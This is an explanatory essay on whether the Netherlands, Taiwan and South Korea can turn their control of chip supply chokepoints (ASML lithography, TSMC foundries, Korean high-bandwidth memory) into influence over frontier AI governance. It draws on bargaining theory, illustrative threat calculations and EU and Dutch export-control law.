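# How small states with technological chokepoints can shape frontier AI governance

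## Which states control the supply chain behind frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, but neither country controls the whole supply chain for the chips they use. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the world's AI processors, and two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, supply most of the fast memory that sits beside them. These firms occupy chokepoints, which are steps in a supply chain that others depend on, have few substitutes for and cannot quickly replace.

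Frontier AI governance is the body of laws, agreements and shared expectations on how developers build, test, secure and release frontier AI models. The United States and China have the most direct control over it, because most of the developers operate under their laws. It is much less clear whether the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea can use their chokepoints to gain a say. Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister, has suggested an "ASML strategy" of "occupying choke points". Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* draws on interviews with former US and Dutch officials. Dylan doubts that even ASML gives the Dutch government much leverage, meaning the ability to change another state's decision by controlling something that state depends on.

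### Why frontier AI depends on compute

Developers have made their models more capable largely by scaling them up, and bigger models need more compute. Compute here means both the computing power used to train and run models and the chips that supply it. According to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, that computing power doubled about every two years between 1950 and 2010, and has doubled about every six months since then.

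Ordinary processors are impractical for frontier AI, so developers use chips that carry out many calculations at the same time, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for video games. A chip calculates with tiny switches called transistors, and it becomes more powerful as manufacturers fit more of them on it. Smaller transistors require finer printing, and very few companies can do the finest printing or supply the tools for it. Chips and chipmaking machines are also physical goods, so a government can stop them at the border, which it can hardly do with an algorithm.

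### From the design to the printed wafer

Engineers use design software to lay out an AI chip's billions of transistors and check the circuit before manufacture. The two largest vendors, Cadence and Synopsys, are American, and the third belongs to the German group Siemens. The market research firm TrendForce forecast shares of 32, 30 and 13 per cent for 2025, which would give the two American companies 62 per cent of the market. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) gives the three vendors a higher combined share of over 85 per cent, counting the simulation firm Ansys as part of Synopsys.

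The leading chip designer, Nvidia, is also American. It has over 80 per cent of the market for GPUs used in AI, according to 2025 estimates cited by the OECD. Other companies manufacture its chips. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design AI chips, mostly for their own data centres.

The next step is lithography, which prints the design onto a silicon disc called a wafer. A machine uses a patterned plate, called a mask, to project light onto the wafer, which is coated with photoresist, a film that hardens or softens under light. The manufacturer washes away the soft parts, etches the silicon underneath, strips off the remaining film and starts on the next layer.

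Shorter wavelengths of light allow finer patterns. A deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machine uses light of 193 nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre, and lenses focus it onto the wafer through a film of water. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine uses light of 13.5 nanometres. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* explains that even TSMC's 3-nanometre process uses EUV for only a handful of critical layers and DUV for most of the others. DUV can substitute for EUV to some extent if the manufacturer splits one fine pattern over several exposures. At the 7-nanometre generation, that takes up to 34 patterning steps, against nine with EUV. Because DUV remains useful for advanced chips, governments have fought over exports of DUV machines as well as EUV ones.

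EUV light is hard to make and steer. Inside the source, a laser hits a droplet of tin twice, heating it to about 220,000 degrees Celsius so that it emits the light. This happens 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be directed by mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors consist of many layers, each only nanometres thick, and the German optics firm Zeiss is the only company in the world that makes them.

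A rival with a full set of drawings would still lack the skill of ASML's engineers, who work alongside the machines in customers' factories. One of their jobs, according to Dylan, is replacing the wiring around the nozzle of the light source, which nobody has automated and engineers learn only by doing. TrendForce's *ASML EUV Dominance & China’s Semiconductor Equipment Push* (2025) notes that ASML also improves each generation of machines with data from customers' production lines, and a newcomer without customers would not have that data. At the end of 2025, China still made almost none of the advanced lithography equipment it needed, despite its spending on domestic machines. Canon of Japan sells a machine that stamps patterns onto the wafer instead of projecting them, but according to Tom's Hardware no major contract manufacturer has committed to using it to make processors in volume.

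ASML has the entire EUV market. In 2025 it shipped 48 EUV systems and 131 DUV immersion systems, a market where Nikon of Japan still competes. A current standard EUV model costs roughly $180 million. TrendForce estimates ASML's share of all lithography at about 94 per cent for 2024, while Tom's Hardware puts it at about 83 per cent. The difference matters little for AI because the makers of the most advanced chips need EUV.

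### How Dutch the Dutch machine is

ASML makes only about 15 per cent of the parts of an EUV machine, by TrendForce's count, and concentrates on research and final assembly. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* lists 5,100 suppliers. A few of them, including Zeiss and the German laser maker Trumpf, are as hard to replace as ASML itself. ASML bought a 24.9 per cent stake in Zeiss's chip-optics subsidiary in 2016. heise online's *Lithography systems* names Zeiss and Trumpf as a reason ASML can raise its output only gradually.

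The American share is even larger. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, builds the EUV light source, which uses Trumpf's lasers. Another subsidiary, in San Jose, develops tools that detect flaws on wafers, and ASML's largest research site outside Europe is in Wilton, Connecticut.

ASML cannot exercise the Dutch monopoly on EUV machines without parts and permissions from the United States and Germany. American government laboratories did much of the early research on EUV. When Congress cut the funding in 1996, Intel set up a consortium to continue the work. This consortium merged in 1999 with a European one that ASML and Zeiss had formed. Tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. ASML gained a licence to the American patents, and in 2001 it bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading US lithography company. According to Dylan, ASML still builds EUV machines under a licence from the US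 Department of Energy.

### Other tools and materials

A chip factory also needs machines that deposit thin films, etch them and inspect the result. In TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, ASML ranks first with $27.5 billion in revenue. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA rank below it, as does Japan's Tokyo Electron.

Japan's greatest strength is in chemicals. The Japanese firm Shin-Etsu sells photoresist, and the alternative suppliers are mostly Japanese too. An interactive map by Globaia overstates Shin-Etsu's position by marking its photoresist as having no alternative supplier. The same map shows a single site in the United States, Spruce Pine in North Carolina, as the source of high-purity quartz, and China as the main source of refined rare earths. *When the chips are down* (Marijan, Pullen and colleagues, 2024) reports that China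 also controls about 98 per cent of the world's gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips.

### Fabrication, memory and packaging

Chip designers such as Nvidia send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. One foundry company, TSMC, took 69.9 per cent of world foundry revenue in 2025, up from 64.4 per cent the year before, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 its share was 72.5 per cent, compared with 5.9 per cent for Samsung and 5.4 per cent for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Zeng (2026), an analyst at IDC, forecasts a 44 per cent share for the full year, using a much wider definition of the market.

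All these figures include chips for cars, phones and household goods. The OECD puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at 90 per cent. For AI processors, TSMC's leadership claimed a 99 per cent share in 2024. That share is probably lower now, since Huawei alone had an estimated 28 per cent of China's market for AI processors in 2025. Outside China, TSMC has no close competitor.

Memory speed limits how fast an AI processor can work. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK hynix's share of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50 per cent, Samsung's at 33 per cent and that of Micron, an American company, at 18 per cent. A year earlier, SK hynix had 64 per cent and Samsung 15 per cent. According to *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026), SK hynix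 built its lead as a key supplier to Nvidia, and Samsung expects the newest generation, HBM4, to close the gap.

Samsung may already have overtaken SK hynix in HBM revenue. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that the investment bank Bernstein estimates third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. These figures are rough because Bernstein derived them from regional export statistics. For South Korea, the order of the two firms hardly matters, because together they had 79 per cent of the market in mid-2025 and 83 per cent a year later. Micron matters more because it gives the United States its own HBM supplier, though not one that could soon replace both Korean firms. The United States has no comparable supplier in EUV lithography.

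Packaging then joins the processor and its memory stacks on a common base. Specialist firms such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States package many kinds of chips, but foundries increasingly package AI processors themselves. TSMC's method is called CoWoS, and Zeng puts the company's capacity target at 125,000 wafers a month. Globaia lists both CoWoS and HBM among the products with years-long backlogs.

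The packaged chips end up in data centres. The biggest buyers include American cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent computing power to AI developers or use it for their own models. American companies are thus at both ends of the supply chain, in chip design and in data centres, with the three small suppliers between them.

### Headquarters, factories and governments

The elements of the AI supply chain that a country's companies supply can differ widely from those produced on its soil, so such a list is not a list of national assets. In *AI supply chain country report*, a University of Cambridge study, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data centre capacity, and record both measures for 47 countries and territories. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland supply nine elements, but production and operations on Swiss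 soil cover only one. Vietnam's companies supply one element, while production and operations in the country cover four, including the assembly and testing of chips.

If the Swiss government wanted to use its companies' position, it would have little to seize or inspect, because only one element of the supply chain is in Switzerland. Vietnam could close a plant, but the foreign owner would keep the designs and customers and could build elsewhere. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither kind of link by itself establishes government control. Private shareholders own most of these companies and managers run them, so a government that wants to direct sales needs a legal instrument. This is usually an export licence, which permits a company to ship a controlled item to a given customer or country. Another state's law may also apply to the same product.

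The three states differ in how much of the production takes place within their borders. TSMC has its headquarters and most of its production in Taiwan, although it is building factories in Arizona. SK hynix and Samsung make their HBM largely in South Korea. ASML has its headquarters and main assembly site in the Netherlands, but the light source and mirrors for its machines are made abroad. The Dutch government can block the export of finished machines, but it has no such power over the light source in San Diego, and ASML cannot complete a machine without it.

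### Small states or middle powers

Many writers call these countries middle powers, meaning states with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China. Dylan uses the term for the Netherlands, and Marijan and colleagues use it for US allies with important chip companies. The Global Governance Institute's *The Illusion of AI Sovereignty* calls for a coalition of middle powers in which Europe would join Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, uses the term more loosely, for "non-great powers (so-called middle powers)".

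South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands are small states in the sense that each is the weaker party in an unequal relationship with the United States. Scholars of international politics use this definition as well as ones based on population or wealth. South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence against a neighbour, and the Netherlands relies on it through NATO. Each would suffer far more from a break in relations than the United States would. They can still be large by other measures. South Korea has more than 50 million people and one of the world's larger economies, and the Netherlands is the 11th largest exporter of goods used in AI, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive. Taiwan counts as a state here because its government makes and enforces its own export rules, even though most countries do not recognise it diplomatically.

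The relational definition suits the question because leverage, like smallness, exists only between particular parties. Liu argues that a country's leverage in the AI supply chain can far exceed its diplomatic weight. But a country with leverage can also be vulnerable. In 2019 South Korea, despite its strength in memory chips, was the weaker party when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals. The definition does hide differences in how much pressure each state can withstand. South Korea, with the largest economy of the three, can withstand more than the others.

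### What it would mean to shape governance

Claims that a small state can "shape" AI governance are often unclear about how much it would have to achieve. They are easier to test against four possible results, ordered from weakest to strongest.

1. A seat in talks. The state takes part in negotiations or consultations on frontier AI that it would otherwise have watched from outside. Nobody has to accept its proposals.
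2. Access to models. Its public bodies or companies can test or use frontier models on assured terms, for instance before release. The developer gives something up but need not build or release its models differently.
3. A changed safety rule. A government or developer adopts a requirement that it would not have adopted otherwise, such as outside testing before release or stronger protection against theft of a model.
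4. A limit on development. A leading state or developer accepts a ceiling on the compute it uses for training, a pause, or a ban on some kind of system.

The steps are ordered by how much the stronger side has to give up. It gives up almost nothing by inviting a state to talks, but it could lose its lead over rivals by accepting a limit on development. A state need not take the steps one at a time, and a seat in talks may not lead to any of the later steps.

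Economic gains such as ASML's profits and Korean memory sales do not count on this scale, because they do not change how anyone tests or releases a model. Export controls are harder to classify. The Netherlands makes frontier AI harder to develop in China by withholding lithography machines, which resembles the fourth step. But if the Dutch government acts because Washington demands it, the influence is American. Crediting the Netherlands with a result requires showing that the Dutch government wanted it and that the other side would have decided differently without Dutch pressure.

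## When control of a chokepoint becomes bargaining power

A stronger state has little reason to accept a rule it dislikes just because a supplier country asks. The supplier's government can threaten to withhold a product if the stronger state refuses. Whether the threat works depends on how badly each side needs the other. Economists and political scientists have studied that question since the 1940s, mostly in cases where a large state pressured a small one.

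### Lopsided dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) describes how Nazi Germany used trade to gain power over south-eastern Europe. Hirschman argued that trade brings power in two ways. The first, the "supply effect", is that imports can make a country stronger and better prepared for war. In an essay on interest.co.nz, the economist Barry Eichengreen sees the same effect today in stockpiles of rare earths and in the shift of trade towards friendly countries. The second, the "influence effect", comes from the power to stop trading. It is large when the partner gains a lot from the trade and would find it slow and painful to replace. A break with Germany in 1938 would have hurt Bulgaria badly but barely affected Germany, because more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for less than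 2 per cent of Germany's.

*Power and interdependence* (Keohane and Nye, 2012), first published in 1977, turned this into a general account of bargaining. Two countries are interdependent if a change in their relationship would hurt both. If it would hurt one of them less, that country can threaten the change more easily, which gives it a bargaining advantage. In a later essay, *The End of the Long American Century*, Keohane and Nye call it a paradox that success in trade can be a weakness, because a country that sells a lot to another comes to depend on it as a customer. ASML is in this position, since the chipmakers that buy its EUV machines are all foreign.

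Trade figures can be a poor guide to who depends on whom. Keohane and Nye distinguish between sensitivity, meaning how much a country suffers from an outside change before it adjusts its policies, and vulnerability, meaning how much it still suffers after adjusting. Two countries might each import 35 per cent of their oil and be equally sensitive to a price rise. If one can switch to domestic energy at moderate cost and the other cannot, the second is more vulnerable. The United States imported about 85 per cent of its bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, but its vulnerability to the exporters depended on how much time and money it would have needed to find a substitute.

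American grain sales to the Soviet Union between 1972 and 1975 are a good example. Soviet purchases pushed up American grain prices sharply, so the United States was sensitive to them. But without the trade, the United States could have stored the grain or given it away as food aid, while the Soviet Union would have had to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. The US government could therefore use the grain trade in bargaining, provided that farm interests did not take control of the policy.

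A chokepoint is a point of high vulnerability, and market share is only a first indication of it. *Technological Chokepoints*, a Tony Blair Institute report by Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026), proposes measuring a country's exposure by how concentrated the supply is, how easily the country could find a substitute, what switching would cost and how long replacement would take. Its clearest example is the British cloud market, where Amazon and Microsoft take 70 to 80 per cent of revenue and fewer than 1 per cent of customers switch provider each year. Sim and colleagues do not think Britain could realistically build a replacement.

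### Jurisdiction over a hub

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) moved the argument from pairs of countries to networks. Markets often concentrate on a few hubs because newcomers prefer to connect to the best-connected firms, and because those firms learn the most. The banking message service SWIFT carried messages for about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The banks that set it up wanted a cheaper and safer replacement for the telex, but they also created a system that governments could use against each other.

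Farrell and Newman call this use of a hub to coerce others "weaponised interdependence". A state with authority over a hub can collect information from what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both could apply to chips. A government with the right legal powers could stop TSMC's deliveries, and could learn from the company's order book who was having AI processors made.

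Farrell and Newman argue that a state has these powers only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies that allow it to give the hub orders. SWIFT is based near Brussels, but the European Union had no equivalent of the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions. It could control SWIFT only when its members agreed unanimously on formal sanctions, which they did under American prodding. The United States had a similar gap on the internet. Many of the main hubs were on its soil, and it gathered enormous amounts of intelligence from them, but it had no institutions for ordering internet companies to cut other countries off.

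If several jurisdictions share control of a hub, their governments have to work together to use it. This is the case for EUV lithography, since ASML depends on American and German parts. Farrell and Newman also think that only the United States, the European Union and increasingly China are in a position to benefit from weaponised interdependence, although others "may still be able to play a disruptive role". But their case studies are finance and the internet, where no small country has a position comparable to that of the Netherlands in lithography. They mention supply chains only as a field where they expect similar patterns.

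### Structural power

The political economist Susan Strange offered a broader reason for doubt. Most definitions of power are relational, meaning that A has power over B if A can get B to do something B would otherwise not do. Strange added structural power, "the power to decide how things shall be done". A state has it if others must work within arrangements it shaped, even when it makes no demands. Strange looked for it in security, production, finance and knowledge.

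A threat to withhold machines is relational power. Dylan argues that the United States has structural power over the whole chip industry because it dominates chip design and influences most of the other steps. Almost any product in the supply chain therefore contains or depends on something American. ASML's machines rely on an American light source and patent licence, and they also contain chips designed with American software. The Dutch government would be using its chokepoint inside a system that the United States largely built and can still alter.

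Dylan's argument rests partly on Strange's view that "information-rich occupations" bring the most power over production, since they determine what others can make further down the chain. This supports the case for American power through chip design, but ASML's engineers also have rare knowledge that determines what others can make. The stronger evidence for American structural power is that ASML's machines depend on many separate American inputs, while the United States depends on Dutch products at far fewer points.

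### Strength on a single issue

Weak states sometimes win disputes with strong ones. William Habeeb's *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation* (1988) explains this by separating a state's total resources from its issue-specific power, which is its strength in the matter under negotiation. Issue-specific power comes from having good alternatives to an agreement, being more committed to the outcome than the opponent, and being able to achieve much of the desired outcome by acting alone.

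Habeeb's cases include the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Iceland and Britain. Britain had a far larger economy and navy, but Iceland depended on fishing, its coastguard could cut the nets of British trawlers, and it hosted a base that NATO wanted to keep. In 1976 Britain accepted Iceland's 200-mile fishing limit.

Keohane and Nye similarly argue that the weaker side may be more willing to suffer, and that its government may be more united than that of a large country with many competing interests. They also note that Canada could use its strong position in oil and gas exports without fearing a US military response. This is one reason they treat lopsided dependence as only a first approximation of who will win. They warn that "a lot is often lost in the translation" of resources into results.

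Tom Long's *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics* (2022) starts from the relational definition of a small state. Long distinguishes the power a state gets from its own assets, from its ties with a stronger state, and from acting with others. ASML and TSMC are assets of the states that host them. Long also considers how much the great power cares about an issue, how far its preferences differ from those of the small state, and how united its policymakers are. A small state is more likely to gain influence when the great power cares little about the issue or its policymakers are divided. Frontier AI is a hard case by this standard because the US government treats leadership in it as a national priority.

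Issue-specific power is also difficult to apply to AI governance. The Netherlands is strong on lithography, but the rules it might want to change concern how companies in other countries test and release AI models. To influence those rules, it would have to make deliveries of lithography machines depend on a safety rule. The other side could then link issues too, bringing in trade, finance or defence. Iceland, by contrast, had the advantage that its coastguard operated in the disputed waters.

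### Two conditions for a successful threat

These theories can be reduced to two conditions. The large state will concede if the damage it expects from a cut-off is greater than the cost of conceding. If D is the damage from a cut-off, p is the probability, in the large state's judgement, that the small state will go through with it, and C is the cost of conceding, then the large state concedes when

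p × D > C.

The threat is credible if the small state would be better off carrying it out than backing down. If V is the value of the concession to the small state, L is what the cut-off would cost its own economy, and R is the damage from retaliation, then the threat is credible when

V > L + R.

The two are connected because the large state judges p partly by estimating V, L and R. If the large state is sure that the small state would lose more than it could gain, p is close to zero, and even enormous potential damage will not persuade the large state.

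Suppose a small state is the only supplier of a machine that a large state needs. It threatens to stop deliveries unless the large state makes companies submit frontier models for outside safety testing before release. In invented units of cost and benefit, a cut-off would cost the large state 100, while the testing rule would cost it 30. The small state values the rule at 40. A cut-off would cost it 15 in lost sales, and it expects retaliation to cost it another 10.

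The small state would lose 25 in total by carrying out the threat, which is less than 40, so the threat is credible. The large state should concede if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 30 per cent, because its expected loss from a cut-off would then be more than 30 (30 per cent of 100), which is what it would lose under the rule.

If the large state threatens heavier retaliation, worth 30 instead of 10, the small state would lose 45 to gain 40. Its threat to cut off supply is then no longer credible, and the large state can refuse, even though the machine is as irreplaceable as before and a cut-off would still do damage of 100.

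| Case (all numbers invented) | Damage to large state | Cost of conceding | Value to small state | Small state's own losses | Retaliation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rule | 100 | 30 | 40 | 15 | 10 | Large state concedes |
| Testing rule, heavier retaliation | 100 | 30 | 40 | 15 | 30 | Threat not credible |
| Testing rule, second supplier | 20 | 30 | 40 | 15 | 10 | Large state refuses |
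| Seat in talks | 100 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 10 | Threat not credible |
| Limit on training compute | 100 | 150 | 80 | 15 | 10 | Large state refuses |

The last two rows use results from opposite ends of the scale, a seat in talks and a limit on development. The large state could grant a seat in talks with almost no loss, but nobody would believe that the small state would stop all deliveries to get one. The small state might accept a confrontation to get a limit on training compute, but the limit would hurt the large state more than losing the machines would. A total cut-off is therefore most useful for demands in the middle of the scale, such as a changed safety rule.

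A state can make smaller threats to back smaller demands. Suppose that if the small state delayed one shipment, the large state would lose 8 and the small state would lose 3, including losses from any retaliation. The small state could credibly threaten the delay to get a seat worth 5 to it, and the large state would be better off granting the seat, since it would then lose only 2.

The credibility condition can overstate the small state's incentive to carry out its threat, because it counts the full value of the concession, as if the large state were certain to give in once deliveries stopped. If the large state held out, the small state would bear the losses from the cut-off and gain nothing. In the original example, the concession is worth 40 to the small state. If it saw only a 60 per cent chance that a cut-off would work, its expected gain would be 24, less than the 25 it would lose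 by stopping deliveries. The chance would have to be above 62.5 per cent for the expected gain to exceed the loss. A government might still go ahead at lower odds to show that it keeps its word, but the benefit would then come from later disputes rather than this one.

### Escalation dominance

The attempt in the example failed because the large state could retaliate more severely. A state has escalation dominance, a term from Cold War nuclear strategy, if it can escalate a dispute until the harm is more than its opponent can bear. It can escalate in the same field (vertical escalation), for example by answering a halt in machine deliveries by withholding parts for those machines, or move to another field (horizontal escalation), such as tariffs, banking or military protection.

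Keohane and Nye describe the same idea as a ranking of power resources. Military force dominates economic vulnerability, which dominates sensitivity. A state losing at one level has a reason to move to a higher one where it is stronger. Moving up also requires greater sacrifices, so states tend to do it only when the stakes are high. In 1940 and 1941 the United States exploited Japan's economic vulnerability with an embargo, and Japan responded by attacking Pearl Harbor and the Philippines. The embargo greatly harmed Japan but did not bring the concession the United States wanted.

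Retaliation has to be credible too. If the large state would lose 40 by imposing sanctions but only 30 by accepting the rule, the small state may reasonably doubt that it would impose them. Escalation dominance therefore depends on how much the stronger side would lose by retaliating, as well as how much damage it can do. Dylan argues that the United States has this dominance over the Netherlands because ASML uses American inputs throughout its business, and because the United States can also apply pressure through its power in finance and security.

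### What a second supplier changes

The second-supplier row of the table rests on the assumption that a rival producer would reduce the damage from 100 to 20. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives another way to estimate how much bargaining strength the original supplier loses. It divides the gains from a joint project according to what each party contributes. A party's share is the value it adds when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the parties could join.

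Suppose that producing AI processors requires one supplier each of lithography machines, manufacturing and memory. Together they create a value of 1, but if any one is missing, they create nothing. If they join one at a time, the last to join adds the whole value. Each supplier is last in a third of the possible sequences, so each gets 1/3.

If a second memory supplier could also meet the whole demand alone, there would be four parties, who could join in 24 different orders. A memory supplier adds value only if it joins third, after the lithography and manufacturing suppliers but before its rival. This happens in 2 of the 24 orders, so each memory supplier gets 1/12. The other two suppliers get 5/12 each. The original memory supplier loses three quarters of its share even though its product is as good as before, and the two suppliers that are still irreplaceable gain.

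In practice, a rival can seldom meet all the demand. If the newcomer can supply only half of it, the same calculation gives 5/24 to the original memory supplier, 1/24 to the newcomer and 9/24 to each of the others. The original supplier keeps well over half of its former share. The Korean memory makers are closer to this position, since Micron could not soon replace them.

The number of governments can matter more than the number of firms. SK hynix and Samsung compete for customers, but both need the South Korean government's permission to export controlled goods. If that government had the legal power to block both firms' exports and was willing to use it, the two memory suppliers would count as one party and together regain the full 1/3.

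These fractions are only a rough guide to bargaining power. Every additional essential party reduces the shares of the rest. If the makers of the mirrors, the laser and the light source for EUV machines count as separate parties, the first example has six essential suppliers with 1/6 each. The Shapley value also gives a share to suppliers with rivals. Under the core, another standard concept in game theory, two identical memory suppliers would get nothing, because the other parties could always replace one with the other. Neither concept includes retaliation, so a supplier with a large share of the gains could still lose a dispute.

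### Time, security and domestic politics

The two conditions don't account for how the effects of a cut-off unfold over time. If ASML stopped delivering EUV machines, chip factories could keep using the ones they had for as long as they could maintain them, so the main effect would be on new production capacity. High-bandwidth memory goes into every new AI processor, so a halt in its supply would disrupt processor production as soon as stocks ran out. Retaliation such as a tariff could start within days, so a small state might suffer most of its losses before the large state felt much damage.

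Over time, the large state can reduce its vulnerability by looking for substitutes. Farrell and Newman note that China reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers after the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. Even customers outside a dispute may reduce their dependence, which scholars describe as part of the economic security dilemma. Using a chokepoint can therefore weaken it for later disputes. Sim and colleagues advise governments to treat control of a chokepoint as a deterrent, preserve it within alliances and avoid using it routinely.

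Security dependence is hard to express as a number. The Taiwanese and South Korean governments would hardly weigh losing American military support against a safety rule the way they weigh lost sales. They may never consider cutting off supplies, even if the United States has made no threat. The United States may also make small concessions or hold back from retaliation to preserve an alliance it values. The formula could count a damaged alliance as a loss to both sides, but the answer would then depend almost entirely on a number nobody can measure.

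The conditions also treat each state as a single decision-maker. ASML's managers and shareholders have different interests from the Dutch government, and they would bear much of the loss from a cut-off. American chip designers and cloud companies would press their government to settle, while others might press it to punish the Netherlands. Keohane and Nye's remark about the unity of smaller states may apply less to a state where one company matters so much.

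States can also gain influence without making threats. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that states such as South Korea, Singapore and India can do so as go-betweens, because the United States and China cannot easily verify each other's claims about AI. A trusted state could run audits or certifications that both sides accept. Small states can also act as norm entrepreneurs, persuading others to adopt new standards of behaviour. Neither route depends on a chokepoint, so success by either would not show that control of the chip supply had given a state leverage.

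### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* draws on interviews about the Dutch-American talks on lithography exports to propose three conditions that a middle power must meet to have meaningful leverage.

1. It controls a chokepoint that the leading power cannot easily replace.
2. Losing access would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. It can withstand vertical or horizontal escalation, at least for a relevant period.

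The requirement for an irreplaceable product keeps the damage from a cut-off high, and the ability to withstand escalation keeps the threat credible. Comparing the two sides' losses is more questionable, because it leaves out how much each side cares about the concession. In the invented example, the large state would lose 100 from a cut-off and the small state 25, so the small state meets this condition easily. But it would not carry out its threat if it valued the testing rule at only 20. A small state that would lose more than its opponent might also go ahead if the issue mattered enough to it, as fishing did to Iceland. Leverage over AI safety therefore depends partly on how much the Dutch, Taiwanese or South Korean government wants a particular safety rule.

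Dylan describes the three conditions as hard to meet. Withstanding escalation is probably the hardest for these states because they depend on the United States. How long they would have to hold out depends on the product. A country that withheld memory chips might have to hold out only until its customers' stocks ran down. A country that withheld lithography machines could have to hold out much longer, since chipmakers could keep using the machines they already have.

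## Who can legally stop an export

A government can credibly threaten to withhold a machine only if its law lets it block the export. More than one country's rules can apply to a single sale, as with the NXT:1980i, an older DUV immersion machine that ASML makes in the Netherlands. ASML needs a licence from the Dutch trade minister to sell one to a chipmaker in China. For most of a year from late 2023, the United States also claimed control over some of these sales, until the Dutch government extended its own rules.

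### Whether the machine needs a licence

The basic law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021). It covers dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Under Article 3, a company needs a licence to export any item on the common EU list in Annex I.

The European Commission updates this list, mostly to reflect decisions by international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. Wassenaar's members decide by consensus, and Russia has created a stalemate, according to Grimberg (2026) in *Managing Dual-Use Technology in an Era of Great Power Competition*. The EU has begun to work around the stalemate. In 2025 it added items that its member states endorsed but the international groups could not agree on, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the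 updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*.

For DUV machines, the EU list sets limits on resolution and overlay. Resolution is the size of the smallest feature the machine can print, which the list calculates as

resolution = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. The NXT:1980i uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and has an aperture of 1.35, which gives a resolution of about 36 nanometres, well below the 45-nanometre limit. A machine without the film of water has an aperture of at most about 0.93. Its resolution is 52 nanometres, so it needs no licence under this entry.

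Overlay is the precision with which a machine places a new pattern on top of an earlier one. The EU list covers immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. The NXT:1980i is slightly less precise than that, so it is not on the list.

Article 9 lets a member state control exports of unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch government used this power to issue the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), published in the Staatscourant, the official gazette. The order at first covered only the more precise immersion machines. In September 2024 the government added those with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, including the NXT:1980i. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) records that the more precise machines moved to the EU list in November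 2025. The NXT:1980i remained on the Dutch list.

Under Article 4, a government can also require a licence for an item on neither list by informing the exporter that the item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to military use in a country under an arms embargo.

### Who issues it

ASML applies to Dutch customs for an export licence, naming the buyer, the end user and the final destination. Customs may ask for the sales contract and a statement about how the buyer will use the machine. ASML can also submit a trial application using the form from the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority. The trade minister has the authority to grant the licence and attach conditions. In 2023 the ministry expected 24 applications initially and about 20 a year afterwards, few enough for officials to examine every sale.

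The European Parliament and Council left the deadline for these decisions to national law or practice. A government could therefore make the smaller kind of threat, such as delaying one shipment, without refusing the export.

Other EU governments have limited power over Dutch export decisions. If the machine is in another member state when ASML applies, that state can veto an individual licence to most destinations. Any member state can ask the Netherlands to refuse an export that might harm that state's essential security interests, but the consultation that follows is not binding. Dutch officials must also check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical sale. If one has, they may still approve the export, but they must explain the decision to the other governments and the Commission.

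Germany has less power over the Zeiss mirrors than their importance suggests. A member state can sometimes require a licence for goods that cross an internal EU border on their way to a customer outside the EU. That power does not apply if a company will process the goods in the next member state. ASML builds the mirrors into its machines, so Germany would need another legal basis to stop the mirrors.

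If ASML moved assembly of the NXT:1980i to Germany, the Dutch list would not automatically apply there. But under Article 10, German officials could choose to require a licence on the basis of the published Dutch list, if they informed ASML of a security or human rights concern. The National Law Review interprets Article 10 as giving other member states the legal authority to adopt the same restriction.

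### Why the decision is Dutch

The EU has exclusive power over trade policy, which includes the regulation, but each member state remains responsible for its own national security. A decision about exporting a lithography machine involves both. Under the regulation, the EU sets the common list of items and the general rules, and national authorities decide on individual licences.

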